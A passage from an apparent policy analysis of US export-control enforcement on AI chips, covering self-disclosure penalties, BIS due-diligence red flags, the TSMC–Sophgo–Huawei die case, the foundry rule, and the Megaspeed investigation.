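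BIS's guidelines suggest how much of that fourfold gap came from reporting and how much from the seriousness of the case. If Applied Materials had reported an egregious violation, its base penalty would have been capped at half the maximum, or 100% of the value. Reporting therefore explains about a factor of two. The other factor of two, between 100% and 50%, is the difference between an egregious case and an ordinary one. BIS had good reason to see Applied Materials' case as more serious, because chipmaking machines, unlike Bosch's sensors, help SMIC produce advanced processors.

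The settled cases also leave out most of what happens to companies. Many self-disclosures end without a fine and are rarely made public, and including them would make reporting look much better. Silence would also look better if the comparison included companies that kept quiet, were never caught and so paid nothing. A company that has just found its own violation needs to know about both groups, but it can't look up that information.

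For a large sale to a Chinese company on the Entity List, the published cases are probably a better guide than the unpublished ones. GlobalFoundries paid a much smaller share of the value of its sales, but Integra, Exyte and Bosch each paid about half. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that half the value of the sales is now a sensible estimate of the penalty for a company that reports a serious violation and cooperates.

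### Two readings of the Exyte case

Lawyers disagree most about the case of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds factories. Its Shanghai subsidiary arranged 13 transfers of 884 items to SMIC's Beijing plant in 2021 and 2022. The items included flow meters, pressure transmitters and devices that protect equipment from voltage drops. Some came from Chinese distributors, and all were EAR99, like Bosch's sensors. The subsidiary knew that SMIC was the customer but didn't realise that moving American goods within China could require a licence. Exyte investigated, reported the transfers and paid $1.5 million.

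Edwards sees the fine as evidence that reporting earns real credit, because the legal maximum was more than $5 million. Troutman Pepper Locke sees it as a reason to hesitate before reporting, because BIS had told companies for years that it rarely fined those who came forward. In this case, BIS imposed a fine of more than half the value of low-sensitivity goods, some of which had passed through other firms.

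Edwards compares the penalty with the most BIS could have charged, and Troutman compares it with the warning letter Exyte might have hoped for. Neither uses the penalty Exyte would probably have faced if BIS had found the transfers itself. For an ordinary violation, the base amount of that penalty would have been at most $2.85 million, the value of the goods. On that basis, reporting saved Exyte up to $1.35 million and was worthwhile only if the chance of BIS finding the transfers itself was above 53%. If BIS had doubled the penalty because Exyte hid what it knew, the break-even chance would have been 26%.

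It is hard to believe the real chance was that high, because American officials have few ways of noticing a flow meter sent from a Chinese distributor to a Chinese factory. On the fine alone, Troutman's reading is therefore stronger, and Exyte would probably have saved money by keeping quiet. Exyte may still have had good reasons to report. It wouldn't have to worry about the transfers coming out later, and a global engineering company needs American equipment, and therefore BIS's goodwill, more than a small distributor in Shanghai does.

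### What a chip seller can take from these cases

A company that discovers an illegal sale of AI chips has no published settlement to compare its case with, and relatively few AI servers would be worth more than the goods in most of these cases. At $300,000 per server, Exyte's goods were worth about as much as ten servers, and the four years of sales in Bosch's case about as much as 240.

If BIS charged half the value of the sale, as it did with Bosch, a company that reported an illegal sale of 1,000 such servers would pay $150 million. If BIS considered the sale egregious, which is more likely for AI chips than for motion sensors, the limit on the base penalty would be $300 million even with credit for reporting, as much as Seagate paid without reporting anything. Sellers of AI chips usually keep only a small part of the price as profit after paying Nvidia. At a 5% margin, the profit on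 1,000 servers would be $15 million, and a seller that reported the sale would lose 10 to 20 times that amount.

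## What sellers must find out about their customers

A company can report an illegal sale only if it realises the sale was illegal. US export rules therefore push sellers to find out who their customers are. Under the rules, some kinds of ignorance count as knowledge, and sellers are expected to look into warning signs. Chip manufacturers must also presume that an advanced chip needs a licence until they can show otherwise.

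### What counts as knowledge

Many licence requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a fact, such as a data centre's plan to rent its chips to a Chinese company. Under BIS's definition, a seller has knowledge if it is sure or nearly sure of the fact, or if it has "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided facts it could have learned.

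If a salesperson suspects that a customer in Singapore is buying for somebody in Shenzhen and tells colleagues not to ask, BIS could argue that the company knew. If the company asked sensible questions and believed forged answers, it probably didn't know. A seller that never considered the question falls between these cases. In 2004, BIS proposed a "reasonable person" standard that would have made it easier to hold such a seller responsible, but the regulations still use the older wording.

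Knowledge in this sense is easier to prove than wilfulness. A seller can know that its customer is Chinese without knowing that the sale is illegal, but it can be criminally convicted only if it knew the sale was illegal.

BIS has started to rely on the full definition of knowledge, although its "high probability" wording dates from 1996. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement that depended on what the exporter had reason to know. It is less clear whose knowledge counts. Export Law Blog, writing about a case against Amplifier Research, noted that the regulations don't specify when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, is considered to know something.

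BIS can also make it harder for companies to claim ignorance by publishing what it knows. In May 2025 it published its conclusion about Huawei's Ascend chips, so a company that buys them after that can hardly claim it didn't know. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says the publication confers BIS's own knowledge on everyone else.

### The eleven warning signs

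BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven signs that a buyer of AI chips may be planning to divert them:

- The customer never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The customer did receive some before then, but has received far more since.
- The customer has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
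- The address is a home, and the order is too big for personal use.
- The address matches or resembles that of an organisation on a US government blacklist.
- The address belongs to something like a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The address is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
- The seller can't find out where the chips will go, or where the customer or its parent has its headquarters.
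- The recipient is a business with no obvious use for many AI chips, such as a freight forwarder or a mail centre.
- The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A customer that rents out computing can't confirm that its users don't have their headquarters in China.

Some of these signs are much more useful than others. Almost every company that has expanded in AI since 2022 shows at least one of the first two. Suppose that 5% of new customers are fronts for smugglers, and that one of these two signs fits 90% of the fronts and 70% of the honest customers. Seeing that sign raises the chance that a customer is a front from 5% to only about 6%. If half of the fronts and 2% of the honest customers can't show that they have enough power, that sign raises the chance to 57%.

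A large power connection is also hard to fake. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would have needed about 50 to 80 megawatts before cooling. Someone can forge a lease for an empty building, but a supplier could ask the local power company whether a connection of that size exists.

A seller that sees a warning sign must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination until it has an innocent explanation. It may not "self-blind", or avoid information so that it won't need a licence. If it can't find an innocent explanation, BIS expects it to ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. It can instead turn the customer away, generally without having to tell BIS why.

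BIS also recommends that, before any sale to a new customer, the seller check when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, and get a signed statement naming the end user. The seller should also get a written assurance from the data centre, and preferably visit it or send an independent auditor. Independence matters because one of the Supermicro defendants allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor.

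In its 2025 guidance, BIS singled out data centres of more than 10 megawatts for extra scrutiny. That is enough power for around 7,000 H200s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the server and cooling. Since November 2026, a foreign data centre has needed only 758 H200s serving Chinese companies to cross the licensing threshold, so a seller that looked closely only at sites above 10 megawatts would now miss many that cross it. According to BIS, the November rule tells exporters and data centres to check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and it doesn't limit that check to large sites.

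### Why a seller may prefer not to look

The seller earns money if the sale goes ahead, and a careful check of the customer can only stop it. The check may also turn an innocent mistake into a knowing violation if the seller ignores what it finds. Even a seller willing to check often can't find out which company will use the chips after its own customer receives them.

Take a $100 million order on which the seller would earn $5 million. Suppose that one in ten such customers is a front, and that a check costing $200,000 always exposes the fronts. Officials discover 20% of illegal sales and charge a penalty of $100 million. Checking costs the seller $200,000 plus, on average, $500,000 in profit from the fronts it turns away. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the law:

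| Legal rule | Average profit without a check | Average profit with a check | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller is liable only for what it actually knows | $5 million | $4.3 million | −$0.7 million |
| Seller is liable whatever it knows | $3 million | $4.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Seller can't sell until it shows that the buyer is genuine | Nothing | $4.3 million | $4.3 million |

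The second row shows strict liability, which in this example makes checking worthwhile if officials find at least 7% of illegal sales. BIS can already use it in civil cases when the licence requirement depends only on the destination, as with an unlicensed shipment to Malaysia. Strict liability is much less effective when a buyer in France secretly sends the chips on to China, because the seller's own shipment to France may have been legal. The "high probability" standard covers some of these cases, but only if the seller had reason to be suspicious.

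A presumption, as in the third row, gives the seller a reason to check even if officials never catch anyone. But it also makes the seller want a favorable result, so the seller may choose a lenient auditor or accept a weak explanation.

A duty to report suspicions, by itself, gives sellers more reason not to investigate their customers. A seller that discovers a customer is a front already loses the sale, and would then also have to report the customer and perhaps answer questions about earlier orders. Such a duty works better if the law also specifies how thoroughly sellers must investigate, or requires regular reports on every customer, suspicious or not.

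### TSMC and Huawei's processors

TSMC's dealings with Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, show how much a supplier can miss about a customer. Since 2020, TSMC has needed a US licence to make advanced chips for Huawei. In 2023 and 2024, it made processor dies for Sophgo, which ordered them as if they were its own products. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes Sophgo as an ally of Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines.

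In autumn 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2025). The die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the US Commerce Department. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei, but the United States blacklisted it in January 2025.

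PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* gives two estimates of the number of dies, more than two million and nearly three million. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 to $250 per die.

These cheap components could have provided more computing power than all the smuggled Nvidia chips. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors contains two of the dies, so three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million processors. If each performs 60% as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, together they would provide 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000. Huawei may not have used every die, and it also needed scarce memory, but no known smuggling ring has come close to supplying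 as much computing power.

In April 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case, though it was unclear when or how the case would end (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). BIS normally begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. In August 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, still called the penalty "potential", and BIS does not appear to have announced one since.

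BIS might not have to prove that TSMC knew about Huawei. If the dies met the performance thresholds, TSMC needed a licence to send them to any customer in China, including Sophgo.

#### Was TSMC's notice voluntary?

Under BIS's rules, TSMC's notice would be too late if a US agency had already learned of the violation from another source and opened an inquiry. TechInsights reportedly told TSMC about the die before publishing its findings, so TSMC may have reached the Commerce Department first. But in mid-October 2024, the news site The Information reported that the department was already looking into whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. TSMC said it had approached the department itself and knew of no investigation.

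An informal warning to officials also wouldn't earn credit, and no public record shows whether TSMC followed BIS's formal procedure. The Justice Department would be harder to satisfy because TechInsights was about to publish, and an imminent news story was enough for Extreme Networks to lose its declination.

If the sales were worth $500 million, the answer could change the limit on TSMC's base penalty by hundreds of millions of dollars:

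| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| BIS accepts the notice as voluntary | $250 million | $500 million |
| BIS does not accept it | $500 million | $1 billion |

A $1 billion penalty would therefore suggest that BIS considered the case egregious and gave TSMC no credit for its notice. Alternatively, Reuters' sources may have simply doubled the value of the sales to calculate the legal maximum.

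TSMC was reporting what an outside laboratory had discovered, even if the notice was legally voluntary. TSMC had manufactured the dies for many months without recognising, or at least without reporting, whose they were.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025, BIS responded with a rule for chip factories and packaging firms. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains why a foundry can't easily catch a lying designer. Contracts may forbid the foundry to examine the design files, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from them anyway. A designer can also order a modest die and have another firm package it into a much more powerful chip.

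In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds, so designers could avoid suspicion by staying under 50 billion.

The new rule starts from something the foundry can't be deceived about, which is its own manufacturing process. If it makes a logic chip on a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A designer can't get around this by calling the product a gaming chip, because the presumption covers its intended market as well as its performance. The foundry needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world unless it can use one of three routes:

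1. BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorised". An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging firm on BIS's approved list does the packaging and confirms the same thing.

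Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and the main processor in a 2023 iPhone Pro has 19 billion, so the limit separates most phone chips from large AI chips. BIS's first lists had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and 24 approved packaging firms.

The foundry must send BIS a quarterly report on authorised designers that lists their names, their products and the quantities sold. It also fills in a form about each designer, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many more design them.

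Under this rule, Sophgo could have been neither approved nor authorised because it is a Chinese company. TSMC would have had to package the chips itself, use an approved packaging firm or apply for a licence. Huawei could not have received bare dies to package with its own memory.

For well over a year, there was some doubt about whether the presumption was in force. The worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. Moolenaar warned in August 2026 that a foundry could conclude that the presumption no longer applied either, although as far as he knew TSMC and others were still following it. BIS kept the presumption in its November rule, which settled the question.

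The November rule also closed the second and third routes to designers that are based or have their ultimate parent in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips in pieces that each stay below the transistor limit, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times.

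These requirements will also affect harmless products. If a start-up in Singapore designs a 7-nanometre chip for cars, BIS must now approve the start-up or the foundry must get a licence, however few transistors the chip has. A Chinese designer of phone chips can't become approved at all. 이 reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and on South Korean packaging firms, because smaller designers had relied on the routes that BIS closed.

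A front company in Taiwan or Japan might still pass as an authorised designer, since BIS doesn't vet designers in advance. That gap should narrow from the end of 2026, when a designer can stay authorised only if it has applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS (2026) postponed this deadline from April.

### Should sellers have to report?

American banks already have to verify who their customers are and watch their transactions. They generally have to report suspicious ones of $5,000 or more within 30 days. The law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to tell the customer about them.

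A chip seller can turn away a suspicious customer without reporting it, and the customer can then try other sellers. Megaspeed allegedly kept getting servers through other companies after Nvidia stopped selling to it. If the first seller had to report such a customer, BIS could warn other sellers.

| | What prompts a report | What BIS would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The company finds its own violation and decides to report it | Detailed evidence about a past sale | The company can stay silent |
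| Duty to report suspicions | The company notices something odd | Names of possible smugglers, perhaps before delivery | The company may avoid noticing, or report everything to be safe |
| Regular reports on sales | The calendar | Who bought what, including from honest sellers | A deceived seller passes on false information |

Other parts of the US government already require reports about chips, or plan to. A proposed rule would require federal contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their supply chains contain chips from certain companies linked to hostile governments, and to notify officials within 72 hours of finding a problem (DLA Piper, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require reports of diverted AI chips.

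Companies object that officials are giving them a job that belongs to the government. Winkler (2026) says in *From Compliance Department To Counterintelligence Function* that Washington is "privatizing a function it cannot perform at scale". A server maker has no subpoena power or spies, and even a diligent one may be fooled by well-forged documents. Mandatory checks would also delay orders and might send some customers to Chinese suppliers.

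Checking a customer costs more relative to profit when the order is small. At a 5% margin, a $50,000 site inspection would cost a tenth of the seller's profit on a $10 million order, but more than three times the profit on a single $300,000 server. A duty that applied only to large orders would avoid most of this expense, though smugglers could split their purchases among several front companies.

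Such a limit would also keep the number of reports manageable. If sellers had to report only orders of at least 1,000 chips, Nvidia's estimated 2026 output of 5.9 million chips could lead to at most 5,900 reports on first sales, plus some on resales. That is a tiny fraction of what banks and other financial firms file each year, but BIS's overstretched agents would still have to read the reports and follow them up.

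## How officials' choices decide whether the rules are enforced

A tip or self-disclosure stops a shipment only if an official acts on it by opening a case, demanding records, putting a company on the Entity List or bringing charges. Senior officials can delay or drop any of these steps, so two equally good reports can lead to very different results.

Officials can take a long time to act. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre operator that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but it did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026.

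### The Megaspeed investigation

The Commerce and Justice Departments gave the US government's account in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. The New York Times has reported other events, relying mostly on unnamed officials. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the Times article at length. Singapore's government has given its own account of how it worked with the US.

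| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after its own monitoring picks up suspicious activity | US government |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US government |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US government |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police carry out an end-use check and interview Megaspeed's chief executive | US government |
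| August 2025 | Nvidia's top lawyer emails the agents about the case | The Times's unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help with its own investigation | Singapore's government |
| Late 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | The Times's unnamed sources |
| 12 November 2026 | Singapore complains that it received little help | Singapore's government |
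| 17 November 2026 | The two departments publish their joint statement | US government |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS moves to put Megaspeed on the Entity List | US government |

No charges in the case were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). A week later, prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf. They charged three men but not Megaspeed.

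### The lawyer's email

The Times reported that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents to ask about the inquiry. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Companies often talk to investigators about cases that involve them, but the agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their superior's name. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken government procedure and might taint the case.

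The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Commerce official who told the Times that Kessler told the agents to keep handling the case strictly by the book. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

The Times's sources said officials moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it from any suspicion of influence. If so, the email may have led to the pause even though Nvidia never asked for one.

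At least five weeks probably passed between the email and the pause. The Times still described the Commerce inquiry as under way on 9 October 2025, according to the Investing.com article *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025).

In their joint statement, the two departments said only that the Justice Department "took the lead role" in the criminal investigation after the June check. They did not mention the email or a pause. A Commerce spokesperson separately said the department had acted "strictly by the book".

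When the Times first reported on Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia denied that the company had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The US government says Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. A supplier can drop a customer under investigation without believing it is guilty, but the halt in sales makes Nvidia's denial less reassuring.

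Officials have not published what Megaspeed's chief executive told them in June 2025. Singapore's authorities investigated a former Megaspeed executive but released her because they found no basis for further prosecution.

### Why prosecutors might ask for a pause

Prosecutors often have good reasons to ask a regulator to wait. A company accused in a civil export case can demand documents and question witnesses. A criminal defendant usually has less access to evidence, and gets it later, so a civil case could show a suspect what investigators know. Defence lawyers may also use what witnesses said in the civil case against them at trial.

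Courts generally let the government pursue civil and criminal cases at the same time. But in *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court suggested that it might object if officials brought a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. Officials can avoid that objection by pausing the civil case.

These reasons justify delaying a civil penalty, but they don't explain why BIS's agents, who also investigate crimes, would have to stop work. Prosecutors could have put off the fine and kept the agents on the criminal case.

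The agents' connection to Kessler is a better explanation. If defence lawyers could argue that the head of BIS had been privately in touch with a company that had a stake in the case, prosecutors might want investigators who didn't report to him. The Times's sources described something close to this.

The government generally has five years from a violation to bring either kind of case, so even a justified one-year pause uses up a fifth of that time. During the pause, chips can be moved and employees can leave the country.

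### What would show improper influence

An email followed by a pause doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the case. Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- If the Justice Department asked for the case before August 2025, the email probably had nothing to do with the transfer. A written request should carry a date and perhaps a reason.
- If Kessler only told Nvidia that it could contact the agents, he was at worst careless. If he told Nvidia what they had found, or promised a result, that would be much more serious.
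- If agents had prepared a subpoena or an Entity List proposal and a political appointee withdrew it over their objections, that would be strong evidence of interference.
- If BIS usually restricts a company within a few months of a worrying check, officials would have to explain why Megaspeed took so long.
- If prosecutors issued subpoenas and questioned witnesses after the transfer, the case did not simply die. The December indictment in the Supermicro case quotes text messages about Megaspeed, so somebody evidently kept working on related evidence.

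### Seventeen months without a listing

Officials waited 17 months after the end-use check to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and that delay is harder to justify than the pause. The listing also covers six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred, and it doesn't have to in order to list a company.

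BIS could therefore act on less evidence than a conviction requires. Until November 2026, exporters generally needed no licence to send advanced chips to a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent. Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed, but another supplier that knew nothing of the investigation could still lawfully sell to it.

Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since they interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, and the public had known since October. Officials may have had other reasons they can't reveal, such as protecting an informant.

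The Commerce Department shares these decisions with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, through a committee that adds companies to the list by majority vote. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later, President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks after the Times reported on the email. Public pressure is the more obvious explanation, though officials may have received new evidence in that time.

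### Singapore's complaint

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November that the United States had given it little help with its investigation of Megaspeed (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). The two governments agreed that week to keep talking. On 24 November, Singapore's prime minister said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

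Singapore and the United States need each other's help. Singapore can enter a warehouse and question people there, but it doesn't know where all the chips ended up. American officials can get records from Nvidia and other American suppliers, but they need Singapore's permission to inspect a site. Singapore's prime minister said the country was working on a way for the United States to enforce American export controls.

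American officials may have had legitimate reasons to hold back. US law restricts what prosecutors can share from a grand jury investigation, and some of the evidence may have come from intelligence sources. Singapore also made its request around the time the case was changing hands in Washington, so it may have been unclear who should answer. Whatever the reason, a government that gets little in return may be slower to help with the next inspection.

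### What Congress has asked

Members of both parties have questioned how the Commerce Department handled Megaspeed and Nvidia:

- After the Times's first report in October 2025, Office of Senator Cotton published a letter asking the department to investigate Megaspeed, including any ties to American chip companies. By the official account, it had been doing so since 2024.
- In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Lutnick to investigate whether remarks about smuggling by Nvidia's chief executive had misled officials who were deciding on licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).
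- On 4 November 2026, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Nvidia's chief executive to attend a closed briefing two weeks later.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).
- By 20 November, Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials had influenced the case, as Outlook India (2026) reported.

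Congress can demand documents and embarrass officials, but it can't charge a company or put one on the Entity List. The Justice Department says it doesn't comment on continuing investigations, so the committees may have to wait for the most important evidence. Outsiders may also know little about which investigations are under way. Senator Cotton's letter asked for an inquiry that had started the year before.

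### Trading away a control

Officials can also suspend a whole rule. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed companies. The rule applied the same ownership test to the separate Military End-User List and took effect immediately, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025).

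The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, the White House agreed to suspend it for a year. The National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as part of an exchange in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

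When the year ran out in November 2026, BIS extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving a security reason. China also extended the suspension of its controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). With such short extensions, either government can soon withdraw its concession if the other does. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The ownership rule will return in January unless officials extend the suspension again.

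The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for ordinary goods, because shipping advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary requires a licence anyway. By contrast, a seller could have shipped simple sensors without a licence in early September 2025 to an unlisted company in Vietnam that is 60% owned by a listed Chinese one. The seller would have needed a licence in October, but not in late November.

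An unlicensed October shipment is still a violation, because the suspension didn't excuse earlier sales. But a seller that discovers one may wonder why it should report breaking a rule that the government suspended a few weeks later.

There is a reasonable case for using controls in this way. The statute behind them serves foreign policy as well as national security, and a shortage of rare earths could hurt American defence companies more than a few extra sales to Chinese subsidiaries. A control that Washington can lift also gives Beijing a reason to bargain. But it gives China a reason to create new controls of its own to trade. And if officials are willing to suspend a rule, companies may conclude that officials don't consider it essential to security, as companies may have done when the ban on H20 sales ended after three months.

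US officials have kept some controls out of bargaining with China. The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect despite China's objections, on the same day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Suspending a rule is also very different from being lenient with one company. BIS announces a suspension publicly and it applies to every exporter, but if officials quietly drop a case as a favour, competitors and courts may never find out.

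### The eighteen-fold rise in penalties

The administration says enforcement has become much tougher. In the joint statement, the two departments said Commerce had raised penalties in export cases to new highs, "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". They gave no totals and did not say which periods they were comparing.

The main published settlements allow a rough comparison of enforcement under the two administrations. Since January 2025, Applied Materials, Cadence, Bosch, Exyte and Teledyne FLIR have agreed to pay about $431 million. This total makes the Trump administration's enforcement look stronger because it includes Cadence's criminal penalties as well as its civil one. Under President Biden, Seagate, Integra and GlobalFoundries agreed to pay about $304 million. Both totals leave out smaller cases.

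| Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|
| Total under Trump against total under Biden | 1.4-fold |
| Average per year under each | 3-fold |
| 2026 so far against a year with $16 million in penalties | 18-fold |
| The same, without Applied Materials | 2.4-fold |

Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million under Biden, so an eighteen-fold rise over his whole term would require more than $5 billion in penalties. No known set of settlements adds up to nearly that much. The claim could be true if the departments compared against a year with low penalties or left out Seagate.

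Either way, most of the increase comes from two settlements. Applied Materials accounts for 58% of the $431 million, and Applied Materials and Cadence together account for 91%. The total would be much lower if either settlement had come a few years earlier or later.

Some of the increase also reflects decisions from before 2025. Export cases usually take four or five years, so investigators probably started many of the recent ones under Biden. BIS removed its low penalty caps in September 2024, which allowed larger fines in cases such as Bosch's.

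The administration still deserves some credit, since its officials could have settled with Applied Materials for much less than the legal maximum. But a company deciding whether to report a violation needs to know how often officials act on the violations they find, and it can learn very little about that from a total dominated by two settlements.

### How this affects the decision to report

The earlier calculation of when reporting pays assumed that officials always punish a violation once they find it. If they might not, a company with a half-price offer for reporting should compare:

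½ × chance of a penalty after reporting < chance of detection × chance of a penalty after detection

The table shows how likely detection must be before reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

| Chance of a penalty if officials find the violation | Chance of a penalty if the company reports it | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 71% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
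| 50% | 100% | 100% |

If officials are equally lax with everyone, as in the third row, reporting is as attractive as before. Companies have less reason to report if officials are mainly lenient towards those that kept quiet and were caught. In the last row, a company would do no better by reporting even if it were certain that officials would find out.

Enforcement that can be negotiated probably favours companies that stay silent. A company that reports its own violation gives officials a certified account of what it did, so it can dispute little later. A company that stays silent and is then investigated can still contest the facts, ask a senior official to intervene or hope that a trade deal changes the government's priorities.

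Delay has a similar effect. A company might value money a year from now 10% less than money today. If it expects to pay two years after reporting an illegal sale, but five years after the sale if officials discover it themselves, the break-even chance of detection rises from 50% to about 69%.

More certain enforcement should make companies more likely to disclose their own violations, as the studies of American polluters suggest. Nobody has shown this for chip exporters, but the same reasoning applies, because a company is more likely to confess if it thinks officials will act on what they find.

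Large companies with access to senior officials are the most likely to count on negotiation. A small distributor can't expect the head of BIS to give its lawyer permission to contact investigators. If large companies expect special treatment, the government could lose reports from the firms with the best records and the largest sales.

These cases may also discourage employees from sending tips to BIS. A compliance officer who reports a customer risks their career, and has less reason to do so if the case might stall. Fewer tips would also mean fewer self-disclosures, because large companies report themselves partly out of fear that their own staff will report them first.

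However, officials who treat a company leniently usually can't bind their successors to do the same. An illegal sale in December 2026 could still lead to a case in late 2031, well into the next president's term. A company that expects lenient treatment now may therefore do better to report a violation and get a signed settlement while the same officials are in office.
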